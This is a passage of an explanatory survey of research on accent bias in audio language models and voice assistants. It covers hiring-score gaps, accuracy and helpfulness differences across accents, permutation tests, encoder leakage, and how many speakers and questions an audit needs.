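The scores are hard to interpret without the significance tests, because chance alone produces a score above zero. With 68 speakers per group and a trait the model assigns to half of them, the expected score is about 5 even if the model ignores accent. Lin, Hirota and colleagues therefore reassigned speakers to groups at random 10,000 times, keeping each speaker's recordings together, and checked how often the shuffled data gave a score as high as the real one.

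Gemini's hobby suggestions varied significantly with the speaker's accent, but its assessments of job candidates scored zero for variation by accent. The model evidently had information about accent and used it to suggest hobbies, but this test did not show it using accent to assess candidates. Companies may have trained their models more carefully to avoid bias in hiring, where it is an obvious risk, than in small talk.

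The zero is compatible with the results of Ahia and colleagues for three reasons. *VIBE* compared second-language speakers only with one another, so it would miss a penalty that affected all six groups equally compared with Americans. The speakers were also reading a set paragraph, not answering an interview question, and a model may judge every such "candidate" the same. Finally, sorting assessments into broad categories can hide a drop of half a point on a seven-point scale. In the second collection, seven of the 12 models did show small but significant differences by accent in how they treated candidates.

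### Acoustic distance and human raters

If models learned mostly from American speech, their scores might fall as an accent gets further from it. To test this, a researcher can measure each speaker's acoustic distance from American speech and compare it with the scores. A speech model turns the speaker's reading and an American reading of the same script into sequences of numbers, and the researcher aligns the sequences and averages the differences.

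Five accents are too few for a convincing test. Four non-American accents can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match between distance and score would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Distance is also hard to separate from prestige, since British English is both closer to American English and more admired than many second-language accents. Comparing speakers within one accent would be more informative. If Nigerians with stronger accents get lower scores than Nigerians with weaker ones, a stereotype about Nigerians as a group can't be the whole explanation. The speakers' pace and microphone quality would have to be similar, because these also affect acoustic distance.

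Human listeners also show this within-group pattern. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), listeners rated Japanese-accented English lower than American English, and among the Japanese-accented recordings, they tended to give lower ratings to less proficient speakers. This happened even when the researchers asked only how human the voice sounded, which has nothing to do with accent. Native English listeners marked down strong accents more than Japanese listeners did.

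Human ratings are a poor standard of fairness for a model. In an Australian National University study, 153 listeners rated the employability of 30 voices. They ranked Anglo women first, ahead of Anglo men, and women with non-Anglo accents last (*Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women*). A model trained to agree with those listeners would learn the same ranking. Harvard Business Review (2026) describes an analysis of more than 5,000 TED Talks, which found that speakers with nonnative accents drew less attention regardless of the quality of their content. In an accompanying experiment, accented speech took more effort to follow and made speakers seem less warm and trustworthy.

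Captions do not necessarily remove the accent penalty among human listeners either. *Accents, AI Captioning, and Information Transmission in Earnings Conference Calls* (Li, Shu and Yu, 2026) examines calls in which company managers answer analysts' questions. Calls with more accented analysts had weaker immediate price reactions to bad news, and the accent-related penalties largely persisted after live AI captions were introduced. Companies that adopted captions may have changed in other ways, so this is only a loose parallel to a model that transcribes speech accurately and still gives it a low score.

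Human accent bias also varies with the trait listeners are asked to rate. In *Compensation In Accent Perception* (Kuyucu, Kanero and Bagci, 2026), 137 adults rated speakers with non-standard accents as more truthful, apparently because those speakers seemed warmer. An audit that tested only one trait could find a penalty, an advantage or no difference.

People's actual performance is a better standard than human opinion. *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs* (2025) randomly assigned participants acting as employers to hear either a worker's accent or a version that masked it. The participants then estimated the worker's performance in mathematics and verbal reasoning, which the researchers had measured. The same design would work for an audio model. If the model scores accented speakers lower than their measured performance justifies, the gap is an error, not just a difference of taste.

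### A score gap at a pass mark

A fraction of a point sounds minor on a seven-point scale, but employers often use a cutoff. Suppose that two equally qualified groups apply for a job, that the model's scores in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and that the averages are 5.0 for American accents and 4.7 for another accent. The share that passes depends on the cutoff:

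| Pass mark | American accent | Other accent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 84% | 73% | 0.87 |
| 5.0 | 50% | 35% | 0.71 |
| 5.8 | 16% | 8% | 0.53 |

The same hypothetical gap of 0.3 points has little effect when most applicants pass, but it cuts the second group's pass rate nearly in half when few do. If the employer averages the delivery score with a content score that accent doesn't affect, the gap falls to 0.15 points. With the same spread of scores, the second group's pass rate at the highest pass mark would be about 12% instead of 8%.

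If a model gives only whole-number scores, an average gap of 0.3 may mean that 30% of speakers lose a full point and the rest lose nothing. An auditor should report the average gap along with the full distribution of scores and the pass rates at realistic cutoffs.

Having a person make the final decision may not help much, because a recruiter who reads that an applicant mumbled may never play the recording. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which 528 people chose job candidates with advice from simulated language models, and their choices reflected the bias in the advice.

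### Tests of newer models

No comparable test of accent scoring appears to be public for the successors to the two Gemini 2.5 models in the Ahia study. Kim, Choi and colleagues included Gemini 3 among ten recent models in *Whose Voice, Whose Avatar?*, but they varied the gender of synthetic voices and avatars, not the accent. Gemini 2.5 and 3 almost always matched a voice with an avatar of the same apparent gender, so the newer model still drew conclusions about people from how they sounded. This result does not show whether it also lowers their interview scores.

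Better speech recognition would not settle that question, because the models in the Ahia study already transcribed well. Other studies, including *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), have examined whether assistants give less helpful answers to users with some accents, but a model could answer everyone equally well and still rate some of them lower. A company that switches to a newer model for scoring interviews would have to repeat the matched-guise test on it, preferably with real people's recordings that the developer has not seen.

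## Voice assistants whose answers change with the speaker's accent

To test whether a voice assistant helps people equally well whatever their accent, researchers give it the same request in several accents and compare the answers. They can compare accuracy when the request has a right answer, but when it asks for advice, they have to compare how useful the answers are, and a gap is much easier to miss.

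### What the makers have published

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early test of whether a voice assistant's answers change with the speaker's accent. OpenAI used its own speech synthesizer to read benchmark questions aloud in three of the assistant's own voices, created with voice actors, and in 27 voices modeled on English speakers from a wide range of countries. The questions came from four benchmarks that test general knowledge, common sense or the ability to continue a text. On all four, GPT-4o did "marginally but not significantly worse" with the 27 international voices. OpenAI also compared how the model handled requests it should refuse, and found no difference between voices.

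This result does not rule out a large gap for one accent. If accuracy fell by nine points for three of the 27 voices and stayed the same for the other 24, the average would fall by only one point. The synthesizer may also have weakened the accents, as other systems do. *VoiceBench* (2024), by contrast, reported its results by accent, and every assistant it covered did noticeably worse with Indian and Philippine English than with American, British or Australian English.

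The launch documents for some newer models contain less about accents than OpenAI published in 2024. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), which introduced GPT-Realtime-2, reports gains in reasoning and in following instructions but no results by accent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) reports scores on three benchmarks, also without results by accent. Google DeepMind warns in *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) that its live translator's language detection "can struggle with non-native accents", but does not report how often or for which accents. The companies may have run tests they did not publish.

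### Accuracy on spoken questions

Two of these models have now had an outside audit. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, had a Google speech synthesizer read 120 short texts in 24 voices, one for each combination of four accents, three age bands and two genders. Each voice read every text in four speaking styles, which makes 11,520 recordings. The models answered a comprehension question about each text, and a program compared their answers with the correct ones:

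| Accent | GPT-Realtime-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |
| Gap between best and worst | 5.7 points | 4.8 points |

The accents ranked in the same order for both models. GPT-Realtime-2's error rate was almost twice as high for Mandarin-accented voices (11.9%) as for General American ones (6.2%).

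Shamsaie and Modarressi checked whether chance could produce such a gap with a permutation test, the same kind of shuffling as in the *VIBE* study. They randomly reassigned the 24 voices to accents 10,000 times. For both models, fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 gave a gap as large as the real one (p < 0.001). The test also allows for the researchers having chosen the two most extreme accents, because the gap in each shuffle is measured between that shuffle's own best and worst groups.

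Shuffling whole voices rather than single answers makes the p-value reflect how few voices were tested. If three American voices get 95%, 94% and 93% of answers right, and three Mandarin-accented voices get 90%, 89% and 88%, the average gap is five points. There are 20 ways to split the six voices into two labeled groups of three, and only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped give a gap that large. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, however many questions each voice asked. With six voices per accent and equally clear separation, there would be 924 possible splits and the p-value would be about 0.002.

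One synthesizer made all the Mandarin-accented voices, so the test cannot separate the effect of the accent from a fault in the synthesis. If the synthesizer distorted words in a way that real speakers don't, any model would make more mistakes. Shamsaie and Modarressi point out that OpenAI's model had a larger gap than Google's, so a quirk shared by Google's synthesizer and Google's model can't be the only cause. Bad synthesis could still contribute, because it would affect both companies' models. The researchers regenerated the 3.1% of recordings that a recognizer had transcribed poorly, which reduces the risk but may also have removed some of the strongest accents. They compared their synthetic voices with human recordings only on open speech models, not on the two commercial ones.

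Both companies have since released newer voice models that the audit does not cover. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* dates from September 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 3.8 Audio from the same month.

### Why overlapping information could cause a gap

A speaker's accent can affect a model's answers even if the model cannot identify the accent. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) tested whether four live voice systems could identify speakers' accents from recordings whose scripts described a country. GPT-Realtime-2 gave the correct accent in at most one of 15 attempts per speaker, and mostly named the country in the script instead. Asking an assistant to identify a speaker's accent therefore cannot replace measuring how well it answers.

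Shamsaie and Modarressi offer a possible explanation for the accuracy gap. An audio model's encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers that marks a point in a space with many dimensions. Changing the words moves the point in some directions, and changing the voice moves it in others. If the two sets of directions are at right angles, a later step can extract the words without influence from the voice. If they overlap, two people who say the same thing get different results.

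The researchers measure this overlap, which they call leakage, on a scale from 0 (all right angles) to 1 (the same directions). They then consider the simplest way to extract information, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers. Under a simplified model of how the encoder combines words and voice, they prove a minimum for the disparity between two groups:

average squared disparity ≥ ρ² × δ² × Λ / m

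Here the disparity is the difference between the groups' average probe outputs, δ is the distance between their average points, and Λ is the leakage. ρ is how much the probe relies on the word directions, from 0 to 1, and m is the number of directions in each set (eight in this study). Whisper large-v3 had a leakage of 0.51, so the typical disparity for a probe that relies only on the word directions is √(0.51/8), or about 25% of the distance between the groups. Reducing the leakage to 0.11 would lower the typical disparity to 12%.

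This result is a lower bound on the average over many probes, so a particular probe may do better. It also applies to the probe's output, not its accuracy, and a small shift in output changes an answer only if it crosses some threshold. An assistant processes the encoder's output much more extensively than a linear probe does, and later steps may correct for the voice. Across ten open encoders, leakage correlated with measured disparity at 0.93, but that disparity was also measured with linear probes. The proof shows how an accent gap could arise, but it does not establish that leakage caused the 5.7-point gap, because outsiders cannot measure leakage in the commercial models.

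Shamsaie and Modarressi also trained an add-on that keeps information about the voice but separates it from the words, whereas the repair described earlier tried to weaken accent information. On human recordings, the add-on narrowed the gap in word error rate (WER) between the best- and worst-recognized accents from 12.6 to 8.6 points, and every accent improved. When they trained it without giving each voice equal weight, leakage was almost as low (0.10 instead of 0.08), but one measure of the accent gap fell only about half as much, so the mix of voices in the training data matters too.

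### A benchmark with almost no accent gap

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, a larger test with multiple-choice questions, found that accent had little effect on accuracy. It introduced BiasInEar, which contains 400 questions in 28 spoken versions each, or 11,200 in all. The versions combine seven accents across English, Chinese and Korean with a male or female voice and two orders of the answer options.

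In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy averaged 80.1% for American accents, 79.4% for British and 79.5% for Indian. For each of the nine models tested, accuracy on these three accents differed by no more than two points. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered Gemini's accuracy in English by 2.3 points, and its accuracy in Chinese and Korean was about 17 points lower than in English.

These results are compatible with the gaps that Shamsaie and Modarressi found. Their models also had only small gaps between American and Indian voices (2.6 and 2.1 points), and BiasInEar has no English with a Spanish or Mandarin accent. The accents in BiasInEar may also have been mild, because it used just two basic voices with instructions to speak in each accent.

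Equal averages can hide changes in individual answers. The researchers measured how often a model chose the same option when only the accent changed, using a score on which 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Scores were mostly between 0.4 and 0.8. Some changes presumably came from small differences between recordings rather than from accent, and they largely cancelled out in the averages. Two of the models answered more consistently across accents when the researchers had them transcribe the question first.

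### Accents in longer tasks

Small differences can add up when a task has several steps. Suppose a caller has to give five details, and an assistant gets each one right 98% of the time for one accent and 95% for another. It will get all five right in 90% of calls with the first accent and 77% with the second, so a gap of three percentage points per detail becomes 13 points per call.

*τ-Voice* (2026) tested complete tasks, with voice agents from three companies handling simulated retail customers. Adding accents to clean speech had very different effects:

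| Agent | Success, clean speech | Success with accents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 45% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 60% |
| xAI | 48% | 30% |

Accents lowered task success by 10 points on average, compared with 4 points for background noise and 7 for realistic turn-taking. Google's agent was barely affected by accents, but OpenAI's still completed more tasks with them than Google's did without them. The agent with the smallest gap was therefore not the best choice for a customer with an accent.

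The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. The accents came from synthetic voices, and xAI's success rate fell by 18 points with accents alone but by only 10 with accents, noise and turn-taking combined. Either the conditions interact in an odd way or the estimates contain a lot of chance variation.

### Polite answers that help less

Many requests have no single correct answer to compare a response with. For *The Voice Behind the Words*, researchers wrote 40 questions covering eight everyday situations. A voice-cloning system read each one with and without hesitations, in six accents, using one male and one female voice per accent. Three audio models (LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni) responded to all 960 recordings, producing 2,880 answers. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answers without any information about the speaker.

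The answers were about equally polite for all accents. In comparisons of two answers to the same question, 88% of judgments about respect were ties. But the judge rated answers to Eastern European speakers as less helpful in 192 comparisons and more helpful in 142 (p = 0.007). Most of the least helpful answers were generic, and few were rude or garbled. The least helpful answers were about half as long as the most helpful ones, with a median of 269 characters compared with 517.

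The statistical evidence for an accent effect is weak. The Eastern European accent stood out only because it had the lowest win rate of the six, and correcting for six accents raises the p-value from 0.007 to about 0.04. When the judge instead rated each answer separately from one to five, accent had no significant effect (p = 0.33).

Each accent also had only two voices. The four voices in a comparison of two accents can be split into labeled pairs in only six ways, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.33. One unusual or poorly cloned voice could produce the whole difference. Answers to the Eastern European woman received the lowest average rating, 3.15, while answers to the man with the same accent averaged about 3.5.

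Transcription errors may explain part of the gap in LFM2-Audio, which had the largest differences in helpfulness between accents. Its word error rate was 57% for Eastern European voices and 15% for southern British ones, though it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni transcribed the Eastern European voices more accurately than any others. Choosing a better model would have removed most of the poor answers, since Qwen3-Omni gave only four of the 879 low-rated answers.

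### Human judges and model judges

People saw larger differences between the answers than Gemini, the model judge, did. The researchers asked 18 people to pick the most and least helpful answers from sets of four. Gemini did a similar task with all six answers. The researchers used these choices to estimate the probability that each accent's answer would be the best of the six. If accent made no difference, every probability would be about 0.17.

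| Accent of the question | Probability, human judges |
|---|---|
| Indian | 0.25 |
| Mainstream US | 0.20 |
| Latin American | 0.16 |
| Southern British | 0.15 |
| Chinese | 0.13 |
| Eastern European | 0.11 |

The model judge's probabilities ranged only from 0.15 to 0.18. Dividing one accent's probability by the sum of two accents' probabilities gives the chance that its answer would win a direct comparison. An answer to an Eastern European speaker would beat one to an Indian speaker 31% of the time with human judges. With the model judge, even the lowest-ranked accent would beat the highest-ranked 45% of the time. The human judges found answers to Eastern European and Chinese speakers significantly less helpful than answers to US speakers, while the model judge found no significant difference.

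An audit that used only the model judge could therefore have missed the gap. On the 44 sets that both had judged, the model agreed with people about which answer was worst 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. That may be good enough to find answers worth checking, but not to conclude that there is no gap.

The human ratings are not conclusive either. Eighteen people made the 420 usable judgments, so each judged many sets, and the answers came from only two voices per accent. The ranking also doesn't follow the accents' prestige, since Indian came first and southern British fourth. More judges would make the ratings of these answers more reliable, but showing that accent caused the differences would require more speakers.

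### Differences that no single answer reveals

A person who gets generic advice cannot know that somebody with a different accent would have received a better answer. A reviewer may find nothing to correct, because the advice is polite and contains no mistakes. The problem shows up only when someone compares many answers across groups, since any single poor answer could just as well have gone to a speaker with another accent. In the study of the 2,880 answers, 42% of those to the Eastern European woman got a low rating, compared with 25% for the southern British woman.

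The *VIBE* score, described in the previous section, measures such differences. Suppose a model suggests chess to 40% of one group and 20% of another, and hiking to everyone else. The average for chess is 30%, so each group is 10 points from the average on both hobbies. For each group, half the sum of these deviations is 0.1. Dividing by 1 − 1/2 and multiplying by 100 gives a *VIBE* score of 20, although no individual suggestion is wrong.

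Whether such a difference is unfair depends partly on the request. In the hobby task, the prompt included an instruction to rely on "the implicit context from the audio". This encourages the model to guess about the speaker from their voice, which may be one reason that task had the highest average accent score. Different hobby suggestions may also be equally good, whereas a vaguer answer to the same question is worse.

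Lin, Hirota and colleagues checked their accent results on a second collection, with different sentences and a partly different set of first languages. The 12 models ranked in a similar order on both (correlation 0.76, p = 0.004), so the ranking is unlikely to have depended on one script or set of speakers. However, this does not show that the models made the same assumptions about the same accents.

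The correlation may also partly reflect how varied a model's answers are. A model that suggests many different hobbies will have larger differences between groups by chance, whatever recordings it receives. The researchers limited this effect by ignoring traits that appeared fewer than ten times. They could also subtract each model's average score on the shuffled data from its actual score, which would show how far it exceeds chance.

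A low *VIBE* score doesn't prove that a model is fair, as Lin, Hirota and colleagues acknowledge. In the job task, most models gave nearly everyone average competence and pay. A model that ignores the speaker treats all groups alike, but its assessments are useless.

### How many trials a five-point gap requires

Small accuracy gaps are also hard to see because they require many trials. Suppose that an assistant gets 94% of questions right for one accent and 89% for another. In a paired test, the auditor asks every question in both accents, and only questions with different outcomes provide evidence of a gap. Let b be the share that the assistant gets right only for the first accent, and c the share it gets right only for the second. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual threshold of 0.05, the number of question pairs is about

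n = 7.84 × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

The number 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the same constants as in the earlier formula for speakers. The gap, b − c, is 0.05, but the answer also depends on how often the second accent does better by chance:

| Right only for the first accent | Right only for the second accent | Question pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 150 |
| 7% | 2% | 275 |
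| 10.3% | 5.3% | 485 |

In the last row, mistakes in the two accents are unrelated, so pairing doesn't help. An auditor who doesn't know in advance how the mistakes will overlap should plan for about 500 pairs.

Some studies use far fewer samples. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) compared four models by age, gender and language, using 120 audio samples per group. That can be enough to detect very large gaps. But if accuracy were 94% in one group of 120 and 89% in a separate group of the same size, the margin of error for that five-point gap would be about seven points either way.

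Five hundred questions are enough only to compare the particular voices in the test. To draw conclusions about an accent, the auditor also needs enough speakers. If accuracy typically varies by three points between people with the same accent, the earlier formula gives about six speakers per accent for a five-point gap. If it varies by five points, the formula gives 16. Shamsaie and Modarressi used six voices per accent, which may be enough for similar voices from one synthesizer. Human speakers probably vary more, so a test with real people would need more speakers.
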